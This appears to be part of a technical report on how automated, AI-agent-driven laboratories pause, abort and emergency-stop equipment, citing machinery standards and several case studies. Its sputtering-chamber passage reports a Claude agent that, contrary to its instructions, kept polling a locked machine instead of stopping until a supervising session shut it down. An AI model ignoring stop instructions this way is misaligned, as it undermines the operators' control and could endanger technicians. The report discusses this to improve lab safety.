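When an action cannot be idempotent, each request needs its own identifier so that the device can ignore a second copy. PUDA's messaging system can store and replay commands, which helps with long tasks and later audits. But if a driver crashed after dispensing a reagent and before recording it, a replay could dispense the reagent again. In the Lab Agent Protocol, each human approval for a hazardous task works only once and only with the exact settings approved, so the instrument would refuse a second copy of the request.

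Sometimes a repeat is intentional. When the agent in the RoboChem-Flex campaign planned to repeat its failed first run, the new request carried the suffix "r2", and the script needed a special option to permit the retry. Both measures help distinguish a deliberate repeat from an accidental one.

A late stop command can also stop the wrong campaign. The agent sent its stop request to an address for RoBridge's "current" campaign rather than a specific one. If the network delayed a duplicate of that request until the next campaign had begun, the duplicate could stop the new campaign. Including the campaign's identifier in the command would prevent this.

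### Resuming after a pause

Before a run resumes, a person or a system has to check that the cause of the pause has gone and that the experiment is still worth continuing. In LADS, a device in the Unholding state completes the steps it needs before it returns to Execute. If a new problem appears, the device can go back to Holding.

If the flask's stirrer stopped during the pause, it has to restart before the pump does. Otherwise the new chemical may collect in one part of the flask and react all at once when stirring resumes.

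The reactants already in the flask keep reacting during a pause, so the recipe's author should set a maximum hold time for each step, after which the software aborts the run. Heating or cooling the flask might allow a longer hold, but it would also change the experiment.

The instrument may no longer be available after a long pause. Under the Lab Agent Protocol, a reservation expires unless the agent keeps renewing it, so a crashed agent cannot block an instrument indefinitely. If an agent stops renewing while it waits overnight for a person's answer, another agent could reserve the instrument with the first agent's sample still inside. The instrument's calibration may also expire during the pause. The protocol checks calibration when an agent submits a task, and checking it again before a task resumes would be sensible.

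After faults that seem temporary, such as a lost connection to a device, RoBridge restarts the campaign automatically, but it marks the unfinished runs as failed and does not continue them. If the same fault occurs twice in a row, the robot enters the error phase and a person has to attend to it. RoBridge stores the count of consecutive faults on disk, so restarting the service does not reset it. If the service itself crashes during a campaign, it restarts in the error phase, because the program that was controlling the experiment no longer exists.

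### A plate in the gripper

Suppose a robot arm is carrying an open 384-well plate from a liquid handler to an incubator when a user sends a pause command. The arm needs another eight seconds to put the plate down.

If the arm freezes at once when a run is paused, it blocks the way for other plates, and the gripper has to keep its hold the whole time. The liquid in the wells also cools and evaporates. A well that holds 20 µL and loses 0.1 µL a minute will lose 6 µL in an hour, which raises the concentration of everything dissolved in it by 43%.

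If a pause command arrives while the arm is moving a plate to the incubator, it is usually better for the arm to finish the move. The orchestrator accepts the command immediately and shows "pausing" until the arm has put the plate in the incubator and withdrawn, then shows "paused". The reactions in the wells continue during the pause, so the software has to count the pause as incubation time. Otherwise a one-hour pause would turn a 20-hour incubation into 21 hours.

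If the liquid handler is already filling the next plate, it can finish that plate, but then it has to wait because the arm is unavailable. In LADS this is a reason to suspend the liquid handler, since the cause is outside it. The incubator and any instruments working on other plates can keep running.

If the incubator door fails to open, the arm needs somewhere else to put the plate, and the plate's original position may no longer be free. The orchestrator should therefore reserve a spare position, preferably one with a lid, before the arm picks up the plate. If a person reaches into the arm's path, the arm must stop immediately, even if this ruins the plate.

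Resuming a run is simple if the plate is in the incubator and the software has recorded when it arrived, but harder if the software crashed while the plate was in the gripper. According to the OPC Foundation, a device that starts a new protocol typically first homes its handling systems, meaning it moves them to a known reference position. An arm that did this while holding a plate could hit another instrument or spill the samples, so a sensor or a person should check whether the gripper is empty before the arm moves again.

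## Emergency stops and safe states

If someone reaches into the path of a robot arm, the arm has to stop even if the software moving it has crashed. A software abort cannot guarantee this, because it needs a working orchestrator, network and driver. An emergency stop bypasses all three. In the usual wired design, pressing a red button opens an electrical circuit. A safety relay detects this and releases the contactors, heavy-duty switches that then cut power to the motors. A broken wire also opens the circuit, so it stops the arm rather than disabling the button.

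Two international standards cover most of what is required for emergency stops and safe states. ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets out what an emergency stop has to do, and IEC 60204-1 deals with the electrical equipment. ISO 13850 requires the stop to be available at all times, to need only a single human action and to override every other function of the machine. The stop must not interfere with other protection, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people.

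The stop also has to latch, meaning it stays in force until a person resets it by hand at the device, typically by twisting the button. Until then, no start command may affect the stopped equipment. This is useful with AI agents because they may keep resending a move to a stopped arm, much as Claude kept retrying the foamy well at Genentech.

Releasing the emergency stop button must not restart the machine. In its guide to the EU's Machinery Directive, the European Commission gives the same general rule for releasing an ordinary stop and for closing a guard door. In an automated laboratory, a robot arm could start at once if the orchestrator is still resending a queued move when someone releases the button. The orchestrator should therefore drop its queued commands when the emergency stop activates, and wait for a person to start the run again.

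An independent stop can still use software or radio. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a work cell at Siemens in which a dedicated safety controller sends the stop to a robot over industrial Wi-Fi. Sequence numbers and checksums reveal lost or damaged messages, and a watchdog acts when messages stop arriving. A stop button on a laboratory's dashboard has none of this protection if its command goes through the orchestrator.

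ISO regards an emergency stop as an addition to guards and interlocks, never a replacement. At night there may be nobody to press it. It is also the wrong protection for someone about to repair the arm, because a colleague could release the button. According to *Group Safety Standards IEC60204-1*, a summary by the safety equipment manufacturer IDEC, IEC 60204-1 requires a separate switch for repairs that disconnects the machine from its supply and that the repairer can lock in the off position.

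### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1 sorts stops by what happens to the power of the machine's actuators, the motors and other mechanisms that make it move.

| Category | What happens to the power | Example | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | It goes off at once | An arm's motors lose power and its brakes clamp the joints | Yes |
| 1 | It stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | A centrifuge's motor slows the rotor, then loses power | Yes |
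| 2 | It stays on after the machine has stopped | An arm holds a plate still with its motors on | No |

Designers choose a stop category based on a risk assessment. Cutting the power immediately is not always the fastest way to stop a machine. A centrifuge rotor that behaves like a 5 kg disc with a radius of 10 cm stores about 31 kJ at 15,000 revolutions a minute, as much as a one-tonne car at 28 km/h. With the power off in a category 0 stop, the motor cannot brake the rotor, which may coast for minutes. A category 1 stop uses the motor to stop the rotor much sooner, but only if the motor's controller still works. A timer should therefore cut the power after a set time in any case.

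Category 2 suits an ordinary pause. It is presumably excluded from emergency stops because a fault in the control system could set the machine moving again. The European Commission gives this risk as the reason for cutting the energy supply even after a normal stop. If a machine has to stay powered for operational reasons, the Machinery Directive requires the control system to monitor that the machine stays stopped.

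### When cutting the power is dangerous

Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* gives the example of a cold mill, which holds sheet metal under high tension. If the power goes off at once, the tension stays in the sheet, which may break. A category 1 stop can first lower the tension gradually. For a fire, the article recommends category 0 because people have to get out immediately. That may be right for a mill, but a reactor that loses its cooling could make the fire worse.

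A two-legged robot that loses power while walking falls over, possibly onto someone. Ding and colleagues point out that machinery standards assume a machine without power is harmless, a mismatch they call the fail-passive gap. In their work cell, the emergency stop makes the robot halt and keep its balance with the motors on. They compare this tentatively to a category 1 stop, because they have not established when, or whether, the robot finally loses power. The stop depends on the robot's balancing software, which runs on an ordinary computer, and the team claims no safety rating for that last step.

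A heated reactor has a similar weakness, since its safe state may depend on a stirrer and a cooling pump that could fail. Keeping them on need not conflict with the ban on category 2, because the button can cut power to the robot arm, the feed pump and the heater while the cooling stays outside its control. ISO notes that some auxiliary equipment may have to keep running, such as magnetic chucks that hold a workpiece.

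The stirrer is a harder problem because the emergency stop has to halt it if it has caught someone's sleeve, but should leave it turning if the flask is overheating. A better design makes the stirrer impossible to touch, for instance by driving it with magnets inside a closed vessel, so that the emergency stop can leave it running. Two separate buttons would be a poor solution, because under ISO 13850 nobody should have to think about the effects before pressing.

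### Safe states for common equipment

The table lists typical safe states. They are based on how the equipment works rather than on a particular standard, so each laboratory would have to adapt them to its own materials.

| Equipment | What must stop | What must keep running | What energy or material remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot arm | All movement of the joints | The brakes and the gripper's hold | The weight of the arm and its load; compressed air |
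| Centrifuge | The rotor, under braking if possible | The lid lock, until the rotor is still | The energy of the spinning rotor; samples that may have leaked |
| Heated stirred reactor | The feed and the heater | The stirrer, the cooling, the vent and the thermometer | A hot mixture with unreacted chemicals |
| Gas line | The flow, at a valve close to the cylinder | Ventilation and the gas detector | Pressurised gas between the valve and the instrument |
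| Vacuum chamber | Heaters, high voltage and process gas | Cooling water for hot parts; the valves that seal the chamber | The vacuum, hot surfaces and charged capacitors |
| Light-driven flow reactor | The lamp and the reagent pumps | The lamp's cooling; sometimes a flow of clean solvent | Reaction mixture in the tubing, perhaps under pressure |
| Glovebox | Heaters and any robot inside | Control of the inert gas pressure; the oxygen monitor | Materials that may burn if air gets in |
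| Live culture | Feeding, sampling and transfers | Temperature control, air supply and containment | Organisms that continue to grow |

Some of the protection in the third column can work without electricity. Springs can clamp an arm's brakes, close a gas valve and keep a centrifuge lid locked, so a power cut leaves these parts in a safe position. A gripper that needs power or compressed air to hold a plate will drop it if that supply fails.

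The light-driven reactor is one of the easier systems to stop, because most of the reaction ends when the lamp goes off, although some reactions continue in the dark. A culture is harder to stop. When its incubator loses power, the culture cools to room temperature, but many organisms keep growing at a slower rate, so the power cut may ruin the experiment without making a dangerous organism any safer.

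### The Astra observatory software

For some equipment, the right action depends on what has failed. *Astra* (Pedersen, Degen and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software that runs six unattended telescopes in Chile, Mexico and Switzerland. Bad weather can damage a telescope, so the software closes the dome as soon as a weather reading passes its limit or the safety monitor, which it checks every second, reports unsafe conditions.

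After an equipment fault, Astra first checks which device has failed. If it is a camera, filter wheel or focuser, Astra closes the dome. If it is the telescope, Astra closes the dome only where the observatory has enabled that option, because some observatories have a roof that rolls sideways and could hit a telescope that has failed to park. If the dome has a fault, Astra does not try to close it. It records the fault and leaves the decision to an operator, because a dome that has already failed to carry out one command may not respond correctly to another.

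This last rule can leave a telescope exposed to rain. At the site in Chile, a separate program checks Astra every ten minutes and emails the team about faults, so the warning alone may take ten minutes. Trying to close the dome might work if the only problem was a lost reply, but it might do further damage if the mechanism was jammed. Leaving the dome alone is reasonable if an operator can respond before the weather worsens. At a rainy site with nobody on call, one attempt to close it might be the better choice.

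Astra has much stricter conditions for opening the dome than for closing it. The watchdog that closes the dome can never open it. The dome reopens only when the next observation needs it and conditions have stayed safe for a set time, 15 minutes by default, so that a single mistaken "safe" reading can't expose the telescope. After an equipment fault, an operator has to switch automatic operation back on, much like resetting an emergency stop.

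Pedersen and colleagues report that Astra's own software has not aborted any observing schedule since it went into service in January 2024. They do not report how often each fault rule was triggered, so this is only weak evidence that the rules are right.

The same reasoning applies to an automatic incubator. Closing the door protects the cultures, unless a robot's gripper is in the doorway. The door can close as usual after a fault in the incubator's camera, but after a fault in the robot's arm it should stay open until a sensor confirms that the gripper is clear.

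### Athena's wireless stop

A wired stop button helps only people who can reach it, which is a problem with robots that drive around. A wireless stop can travel with its user, but its signal may not arrive. *Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution for a 50 kg tracked rescue robot developed at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The parts for the wireless stop cost less than €90.

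The handheld sender transmits the state of its button continually. It sends 20 messages a second over two short-range radio links, Bluetooth Low Energy and ESP-NOW, and about nine a second over LoRa, a slower link with a longer range. When someone presses the button, the sender transmits the change immediately. If the robot receives nothing over any of the three links for 300 milliseconds, it cuts power to its motors.

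The robot's motors can run only while the receiver supplies an electrical signal, so they would also stop if the receiver lost its own power. Wired buttons on the robot's arm can cut the motor power even if the microcontroller has failed. The handset also has a button for a soft stop, which leaves the power on.

If the sender transmitted only when someone pressed the button, a lost message could leave the robot running. Sending messages continually avoids this, but a lost connection then causes an unwanted stop. A longer time limit makes unwanted stops less likely but lets the robot travel further before it reacts to a lost connection. Athena's top speed is 1.5 metres per second, so it can travel 45 cm in 300 milliseconds. A laboratory arm moving at half a metre per second would travel 15 cm in that time. With a two-second limit, the arm would travel a metre, which is too far if someone is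 standing next to it.

A short limit makes unwanted stops more likely. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, independently of the others. With only one of the fast links, an unwanted stop would require losing about six messages in a row, which would practically never happen. With only LoRa, it would require losing two in a row, which would happen about three times an hour. In practice, a wall or interference can block many messages at once, possibly on both fast links. Fabian and colleagues did not count unwanted stops, so it is unclear how often they would interrupt a day's work.

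An unwanted stop does little harm if it only switches off a feed pump, but it could be dangerous if it switches off the cooling. When a signal is lost, each device should therefore go to its own safe state. Athena cuts power to its motors, while the two-legged robot at Siemens keeps its motors on and stands still. Frequent unwanted stops may also lead frustrated staff to lengthen the time limit or bypass the stop.

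When the connection returns, the machine should not start by itself. According to IDEC, a wireless control must not create a danger when communication fails or when it comes back. Fabian and colleagues do not say whether Athena's motors regain power as soon as the messages resume. In a laboratory, someone should have to reset the stop before the robot moves again, since a person may have walked up to it while it was stopped. Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety* describes an IDEC system that people can trigger remotely but must reset manually, because a worker might be in a blind spot.

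### One stop for several instruments

An experiment may use an arm, a liquid handler and a reactor from three manufacturers, each with its own emergency stop. A stop button's span of control is the equipment it stops. The span can be a section of a machine, the whole machine or a group of machines, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a catalogue summary of ISO 13850. NIST's *A Guide to the EU Machinery Directive*, which covers an older version of the directive, adds that where machines work together, the button must also stop any upstream or downstream equipment that would be dangerous to leave running.

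Suppose a flow reactor delivers 1 mL of liquid a minute into 10 mL vials, and an arm replaces each vial when it is full. If the emergency stop halts only the arm, the vial overflows within ten minutes and solvent spreads across the bench. The emergency stop therefore has to stop the reagent pumps too. It also has to switch off the reactor's lamp, because the liquid standing in the tubing would otherwise absorb far more light than planned and might overheat. The lamp's fan should keep running until the lamp has cooled.

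A laboratory can connect every stop button and every instrument's stop input to one safety controller. Pressing any button then stops the whole group, in a set order if necessary. The European Commission expects complex machinery to stop in sequence where safety requires it. The controller should also signal the stop to the orchestrator, so that the orchestrator does not send more plates to a stopped arm, but it should never wait for a reply before acting.

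It is less clear how much equipment one button should cover. A button that stops the whole room is easy to understand, and a person in a hurry can hit the nearest one, but it interrupts every experiment. Smaller zones protect more of the work, but someone may press a button that does not control the machine trapping a colleague. A sensible minimum is for each button to stop every moving machine that a person standing at it could reach or see injuring someone. Enclosed experiments in other parts of the room can continue. A robot that moves between zones has to respond to the buttons in each of them.

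Conflicting commands are another risk in a shared laboratory. The Machinery Directive gives stop controls priority over start controls. When a machine has several control positions, using one must disable the others, except for their stop controls. A remote user or an agent should therefore not be able to restart an arm that a technician has stopped to free a jammed plate.

### Separate supplies for ventilation and cooling

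Ventilation and cooling should usually have their own electrical supply and keep running after an emergency stop. If acetone spilled in a fume hood evaporates at 5 grams a minute, it produces about 2 litres of vapour a minute. A fan that moves 10 cubic metres of air a minute keeps the concentration at about 0.02%. If the emergency stop also switches off the fan and the vapour collects in a hood of one cubic metre, the concentration reaches about 2.5% after 12 minutes, which is enough for a spark from an ordinary switch to ignite the vapour.

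According to IDEC, IEC 60204-1 does not include the additional requirements for machines that use, process or produce potentially explosive materials. A laboratory with a robot near flammable solvents therefore also has to follow rules for electrical equipment used around such materials.

Cooling can be just as urgent. In the earlier example of a runaway reaction, a mixture at 110 °C reaches its maximum rate 18 minutes after it can no longer lose heat. If a chiller is holding the mixture at that temperature, an emergency stop that cuts the chiller's power starts those 18 minutes.

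A large chiller needs a lot of backup power, but a small flask can be cooled with less. Cooling 1 kg of the mixture from 110 °C to 30 °C means removing about 160 kJ. The reaction would add at most about 85 kJ in the first hour, since it slows as the mixture cools. Ten litres of cold water could absorb this heat and warm by only about 6 °C. A battery would then have to power only a small water pump, the stirrer and the thermometer, as long as the heat passed into the water faster than the reaction produced it.

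IEC 60204-1 permits some circuits to stay live when the machine's main switch is off. IDEC lists lighting for repairs and equipment that normally needs constant power, such as temperature-controlled instruments and heaters. The standard recommends a separate disconnecting switch for each of these circuits. They also need clear labels, so that a repairer who has turned off the main switch does not touch a live wire. A laboratory should not simply copy IDEC's list, because the heater is often the first thing to switch off when a flask overheats.

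A separate circuit keeps the fan and the cooling pump running when someone presses the emergency stop or when another instrument trips its circuit breaker. If the whole building loses power, the fan and pump need a battery or a generator.

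## When stopping is slow, partial or impossible

A battery can keep a stirrer and a cooling pump running through a power cut, but something still has to stop the feed. That stop may take effect late, reach only part of the equipment or not exist. A September 2026 study in which Claude models ran a real sputtering system gives several examples.

### Claude models and a sputtering chamber

Penkov and colleagues had an AI agent make X-ray mirrors at Zhejiang University in China. Each mirror was a stack of 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, and each pair had to be 6.85 nanometres thick. The machine makes the layers in a vacuum chamber, where a plasma (an electrical discharge in low-pressure gas) knocks atoms off a block of ruthenium or carbon and the atoms settle on a glass plate. The agent wrote the recipes, and the machine's control software carried them out. With the agent's first recipe,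 each pair took 165 seconds to deposit, so a whole mirror took about an hour and a half.

The first run used Claude Opus 5 and the later ones used Claude Fable 5.1. The pairs in the first two mirrors were about 20% too thick, mainly because the recorded rate for carbon was wrong. After the agent received the measurements, it corrected the recipe and came within 2.3% and then 0.8% of the target.

The agent had 16 software tools. Twelve only read information, and the other four let it check, upload, start and abort recipes. It had no tool for pausing a recipe. A further tool for commanding single devices needed higher permission, and the control software rejected such commands anyway while a recipe was running. To shut off one gas during a run, the agent would have had to abort the whole recipe.

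The abort command returned as soon as the control software accepted it, but the shutdown took about 30 seconds. If the recipe had opened a dialog box on the operator's screen, the box stayed open after the abort and could stall the shutdown until someone dismissed it, which at night might not happen until morning. Penkov and colleagues therefore recommend following every command with a second call that reads the machine's state.

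The agent's instructions also limited it to checking a run once every two minutes at most. A fault that occurred just after one check could go unnoticed until the next, and the shutdown would then take another half minute. In that time the machine deposits most of a pair of layers.

When a step failed, the software paused the recipe, but the valves stayed open and gas kept flowing because the machine's configuration defined no hold state. Pauses were common. In five executions in a row, the pressure controller did not respond to the first setting, and each time the agent chose to retry, which worked. At the flow rate used for an earlier, human-made mirror (80 cubic centimetres a minute), a 14-hour overnight pause would let in about 67 litres of gas, measured at normal pressure. This would mostly just waste gas if the gas were inert and the pumps were working, but it could be dangerous if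 the gas were toxic or flammable.

The agent couldn't always detect problems. In the first run, it aborted one attempt after the software rejected a parameter name. In the next attempt, no plasma formed. The power supplies were delivering 0 volts, but the agent was receiving an outdated reading. A researcher at the machine noticed that there was no plasma and ordered the abort. The team never established the cause.

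In the second run the operator forgot to load a glass plate. The machine has no sensor for one, so it carried out every step on an empty holder and finished normally. A thickness measurement the same day revealed the mistake. The agent's instructions also contained a wrong target, so the recipe left a throttle valve nearly closed and a researcher had to release it by hand.

During the third run, the agent's process ended when its login credentials expired. The recipe was unaffected, and a separate AI session supervising the agent got the agent working again. This is a real example of the situation described in the first section, where the agent stops but the experiment continues.

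Later, the control software rejected three uploads because it was in local mode, which blocks remote uploads. The agent was supposed to stop in such a case under its instructions, but it kept checking whether the mode had changed. The supervising session eventually shut the agent down. No recipe was running, so the agent did no damage. But a technician might choose local mode to work on the machine, and an agent that is still waiting could start a recipe soon after she switches back.

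The study covers one machine, one pair of materials and four scored mirrors, so it is weak evidence of how often such faults occur. The 30-second figure is approximate. The study does not include an abort during a live deposition, because both aborted attempts in the chamber took place without plasma and all the later executions ran to the end. Nobody deliberately tried to defeat the software's safety limits.

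Oleksiy Penkov, the lead author, founded and owns APS Technology, which sells the control software and the electronic notebook used in the study. One co-author is a minority shareholder in the company, and another is a director of the firm that built the machine. They had a commercial reason to play down defects, yet they list 16, most of them still open. They attribute none of the 16 to the agent, and they separately report its refusal to stop checking as a bad decision.

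### Steps that cannot be interrupted

On the RoboChem-Flex robot, RoBridge always lets the current run finish after a stop request. Möller and colleagues do not report how long this takes. A full run takes an estimated 27 to 115 minutes, inferred from their run records by adding the average 25 minutes for handling and measurement to the permitted 2 to 90 minutes in the reactor.

| Time in the reactor | Wait if the stop comes at the start of the run | Average wait if the stop comes at a random moment |
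| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 minutes | 27 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 16 minutes | 41 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 55 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 90 minutes | 115 minutes | 58 minutes |

One run with 30 minutes in the reactor took 57 minutes, close to the estimate. Another took ten minutes longer than estimated, so "stopping" could take about two hours in the worst case.

Such a wait is usually just a nuisance with 0.65 mL of liquid, but it would be unacceptable for the flask that starts a runaway at 100 °C and reaches its maximum rate in 39 minutes. Only the shortest of the four runs in the table would be sure to finish within those 39 minutes.

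Other steps can be interrupted but not undone. Yang and colleagues give used-up reagents and contaminated wells as examples. If a liquid handler stops after adding enzyme to 200 of the 384 wells on a plate, the reactions in those wells have already begun. Adding enzyme to the remaining wells an hour later would give them a different reaction time, so a short interruption may make the whole plate unusable.

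A program can also block its own stop command. According to Yang and colleagues, many instruments have a query that returns an answer only after all earlier commands finish. A program waiting for that answer may be unable to send a stop command over the same connection. The laboratory should test whether the instrument accepts a second connection, or wire the stop separately.

### Commands lost with the connection

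After a lost connection, the sputtering system's software resends requests for information but not commands that change something, because a repeated command could, for example, toggle a valve twice.

This rule is sensible for valves but poor for aborts, because an abort is safe to repeat if the command names the run. Under the rule, the agent has to reconnect, check whether the recipe is still running and send the abort again, none of which it can do if the connection stays down.

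A command can also arrive and have no effect. In the sputtering system, one wrongly formatted command to a power supply produced no error or log entry, and the supply stayed off. A command to switch something off could presumably fail the same way.

A command may even reach the wrong device. Before the runs in the chamber, a researcher found that the machine's configuration had swapped the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves. An order to close the argon valve would have closed the nitrogen valve and left the argon flowing. The simulator used the same wrong labels, so practice runs could not reveal the error. Only a measurement that does not depend on the labels, such as a gas analysis in the chamber, could reveal it.

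The reason for a lost connection may also be unclear. Penkov and colleagues found that a disabled agent server, a missing access key and a missing software licence all look to the agent like a server it can't reach. An operator who wants to stop a run may waste several minutes checking the network when the problem is a missing access key.

### Processes that outlast the machine

The software may finish an abort long before the equipment is safe to touch. Yang and colleagues mention heat sealers, which close laboratory plates with a hot metal surface that stays hot after use. Suppose the surface is at 180 °C in a room at 20 °C, and the difference between them halves every 15 minutes. The surface then takes about 36 minutes to cool to 50 °C. If the orchestrator reports the sealer as stopped after one second, a technician might touch the surface half an hour too early.

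A centrifuge can also remain hazardous after it stops. If a tube of infectious material leaks during a spin, fine droplets can stay in the air inside after the rotor stops, and opening the lid releases them. Public health guidance that Yang and colleagues cite recommends sealed rotors or safety cups. The status a centrifuge ordinarily reports does not show whether the rotor is sealed or what is in the tubes, so somebody has to enter both in the laboratory's records before the run.

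Yang and colleagues want the control software to enforce cooling periods and temperature limits before a robot or person handles the equipment. In their design, the software also expands each experiment into device commands, including the final shutdown steps. An experiment aborted midway needs its own shutdown sequence, because the normal one is designed for a run in which all the earlier steps took place.

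### Equipment without a remote stop

Some equipment accepts no remote commands. In the sputtering system, a separate industrial controller runs the vacuum pumps and valves. The agent's computer can read the state of the vacuum but cannot change it. This prevents a faulty recipe from letting air into a hot chamber, but a remote user also cannot isolate the pumps if they fail.

The ion source cleans the glass plate before deposition, and people set its current by hand. A cleaning recipe left its gas inlet open, and someone had to close the inlet at the machine.

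Older equipment may have only a power switch. A laboratory can connect it to a relay, an electrically operated switch that software can control. Yang and colleagues include relays in their battery laboratory. A relay is a reasonable stop for a lamp or a simple heater, but it only cuts the power. It won't lower a robot arm gently or signal to the orchestrator whether a valve has closed. Like an emergency stop, it should stay off until someone resets it.

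### Nobody on site

In the sputtering study, people at the machine repeatedly made up for these gaps. They saw that there was no plasma, released the throttle valve, closed the gas inlet and switched the software out of local mode. A remote operator could have done little about the first three problems, even with a perfect connection.

An on-call chemist helps only if she can arrive in time. If she lives 20 minutes away and detection and shutdown together take 90 seconds, the stopping time is 21.5 minutes. Under the 50% rule, she can be relied on only for hazards that take at least 43 minutes to cause harm. When she arrives, the fault may be behind a guard, or the room may no longer be safe to enter.

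An industrial accident in Florida shows the danger of relying on people who have to be called in. T2 Laboratories was a small manufacturer that made a petrol additive in a reactor of more than 9,000 litres. On 19 December 2007, the reactor began to overheat. *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (US Chemical Safety Board, 2009) reports that the operator had a colleague call the two owners at 1:23 p.m. to tell them about a cooling problem and ask them to return. They came back, and one of them went to the control room to help. At 1:33 p.m. the reactor burst and its contents exploded. Four people died and 32 were injured.

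The Board concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause. The cooling system had no backup, and the pressure relief system could not control the pressure from a runaway reaction. Help arrived within ten minutes, which would be fast for an on-call chemist at night, but more people in the control room could not replace the missing cooling. The accident involved no AI and a far larger quantity of chemicals than most laboratories handle, but the same sequence is possible in a small reactor if the only response to a cooling failure is to call someone.

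### Measures that compensate

A laboratory can reduce the need for a fast stop, or set up one that doesn't depend on the network or on people, but every measure has drawbacks.

| Measure | Gap it helps to close | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller quantities | Reactions that continue after the stop | More runs for the same amount of product |
| Shorter uninterruptible steps | Long waits before a stop takes effect | Slower runs, and more places where the recipe must tolerate a wait |
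| Checkpoints before irreversible steps | Faults that the agent cannot see | Extra sensors, or waiting for a person |
| Permissions that expire unless renewed | Lost connections and crashed agents | Network faults end healthy runs |
| Local automatic shutdown | Late or absent people | Hardware, maintenance and false trips |
| Hazardous steps only in staffed hours | Faults that need someone at the machine | Idle equipment at night and at weekends |
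| Refusal to start | Hazards for which no stop is fast enough | Some useful experiments do not take place |

**Smaller quantities.** A small vessel loses heat more easily than a large one, and an accident in it releases less energy. However, a vessel half as wide and half as tall needs eight runs to make the same amount of product. The extra runs matter little when the aim is to compare recipes. A recipe that is safe in a small vessel may still be unsafe in a large one.

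Dilution also helps, by limiting how much a reaction can warm the mixture. Suppose a reaction releases 100 kJ per mole in a solvent with a heat capacity of 2 kJ per litre per °C. At 1 mole per litre, the mixture can warm by at most 50 °C. At 0.1 moles per litre, the concentration the RoboChem-Flex robot used for its starting material, it can warm by only 5 °C. But a dilute reaction is usually slower and leaves more solvent to dispose of.

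Shorter steps can reduce the time a stop takes. If RoBridge had limited the time in the reactor to 30 minutes, a stop would probably have taken about an hour at most instead of two. In hindsight, the campaign would have lost little, because its best recipe, with a yield of 58.8%, needed only 14 minutes, and the one early run that lasted 90 minutes gave a poor yield. But nobody could have known this beforehand, and for a slow reaction the same limit would rule out the best conditions.

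A command to stop the sputtering system after the current pair of layers would take effect in less than three minutes and leave a complete stack. A mirror with 24 pairs instead of 30 reflects less, but the researchers could still measure the thickness of a pair, which was the purpose of the experiment. However, the agent's tools only allowed it to abort the run, which would leave an unfinished layer if done partway through one.

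**Checkpoints.** After the first run, the researchers required every recipe to check that both plasmas were burning before any material reached the glass. The check takes little time and, as long as the readings are current, prevents the machine from continuing without plasma. A similar check for the glass plate, using a camera or a sensor, would have prevented an hour and a half of deposition with no plate in place.

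Checkpoints that need a person can cause longer delays. An agent that reaches one at 7 p.m. may wait 13 hours for an answer, and any mixture it has already made must stay usable until then. These checkpoints should therefore come before the reagents are mixed. Yang and colleagues add that the software should save its progress at each checkpoint, so that after a crash it can compare the record with the actual state of the instruments before deciding whether to retry a step.

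**Permissions that expire.** A pump could have permission to run for ten minutes at a time and stop unless the orchestrator renews that permission. If the connection fails, the pump in the flask example then delivers at most another 10 mL. Something has to check the experiment before each renewal, because a script that renews the permission automatically would keep a bad run going for as long as the script itself works.

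The share of runs that end early depends on how often the connection fails and for how long. If it fails on average once every 100 hours and every failure stops the equipment, about 18% of 20-hour runs will end early. If nine out of ten failures last less than ten minutes and the pump keeps running through those, the share falls to about 2%. In the sputtering study, if permission to run had depended on the agent, the third run could have ended when the agent's credentials expired, although the machine was working normally.

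A temperature switch wired to the feed pump covers more of the gaps described in this section than any other measure, because it works without a connection or a person. The hardware timers on the calcium oven and gas valve at Basel are another example of local shutdown. Someone has to test these devices and update their limits when the recipe changes, and a badly chosen limit can repeatedly stop good runs overnight.

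The automatic action also has to suit the equipment. Closing a gas inlet by mistake may only interrupt a run, whereas an accidental quench ruins the batch.

A laboratory staffed from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays has people present for 50 of the 168 hours in a week, or 30%. Restricting every experiment to those hours would remove much of the benefit of automation, far more than restricting only the hazardous steps. A hazardous one-hour feed could start in the morning, and a harmless 20-hour incubation could run overnight. If delays in a busy laboratory push a feed from 4 p.m. to 7 p.m., the orchestrator should hold it until the next day, provided the reagents will keep.

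Before a run, the orchestrator can compare the stopping time for each step with half the process safety time, and refuse to start if any step would take longer to stop. Suppose the recipe could lead to the runaway that starts at 100 °C. During the day, a person in the building can stop it in time, so the orchestrator accepts the run. At night, the on-call chemist needs 22 minutes, which is more than half of the 39 available, so the orchestrator refuses the run. At 90 °C, the same mixture takes about 89 minutes to reach its maximum rate, so the night run becomes acceptable.

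The check requires two inputs: how long each stop takes, which somebody has to measure, and the process safety time, which may be unknown for a new reaction. Refusing every run without a known process safety time would exclude much of the exploration that self-driving laboratories are for. A laboratory could first run the reaction on a few millilitres behind a shield and measure its heat release. This takes a day or so and still misses hazards that appear only at larger scale.

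### Do frequent stops ruin experiments?

Researchers may object that a laboratory with so many stops would rarely finish anything. The RoboChem-Flex campaign partly supports this objection. At first, the agent's script ended the campaign whenever the analysis of a single run failed, and the robot then stood idle until an operator decided what to do.

Möller and colleagues report that two recipes failed the NMR quality check at first but passed when repeated. The recipe mentioned earlier needed three attempts, and the other passed on its second, with a yield of 48.5%, the best so far. A rule that discarded every failed recipe would have lost the two best results of the campaign's first 20. The operators then allowed up to three retries after a failed quality check, but device faults and runs that showed no product still ended the campaign.

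The robot was in use for 34 of the campaign's 128 hours. Most of the idle time was nights and a 45-hour break to prepare the hardware, rather than automatic stops. Möller and colleagues do not report how many hours those stops took up.

In the sputtering study, too, aborting at every fault pause would have cut short all five executions in which the pressure controller failed to respond, including those that produced the four scored mirrors. Retrying was the better choice because the fault came before any material had reached the glass and the machine could wait safely. If the same fault paused a process that used a toxic gas, the gas would have to be shut off before the agent could retry.

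The damage from a stop depends heavily on when it happens. A laboratory can stop often between runs, or before the reagents mix, because stopping then delays the work but wastes no sample.

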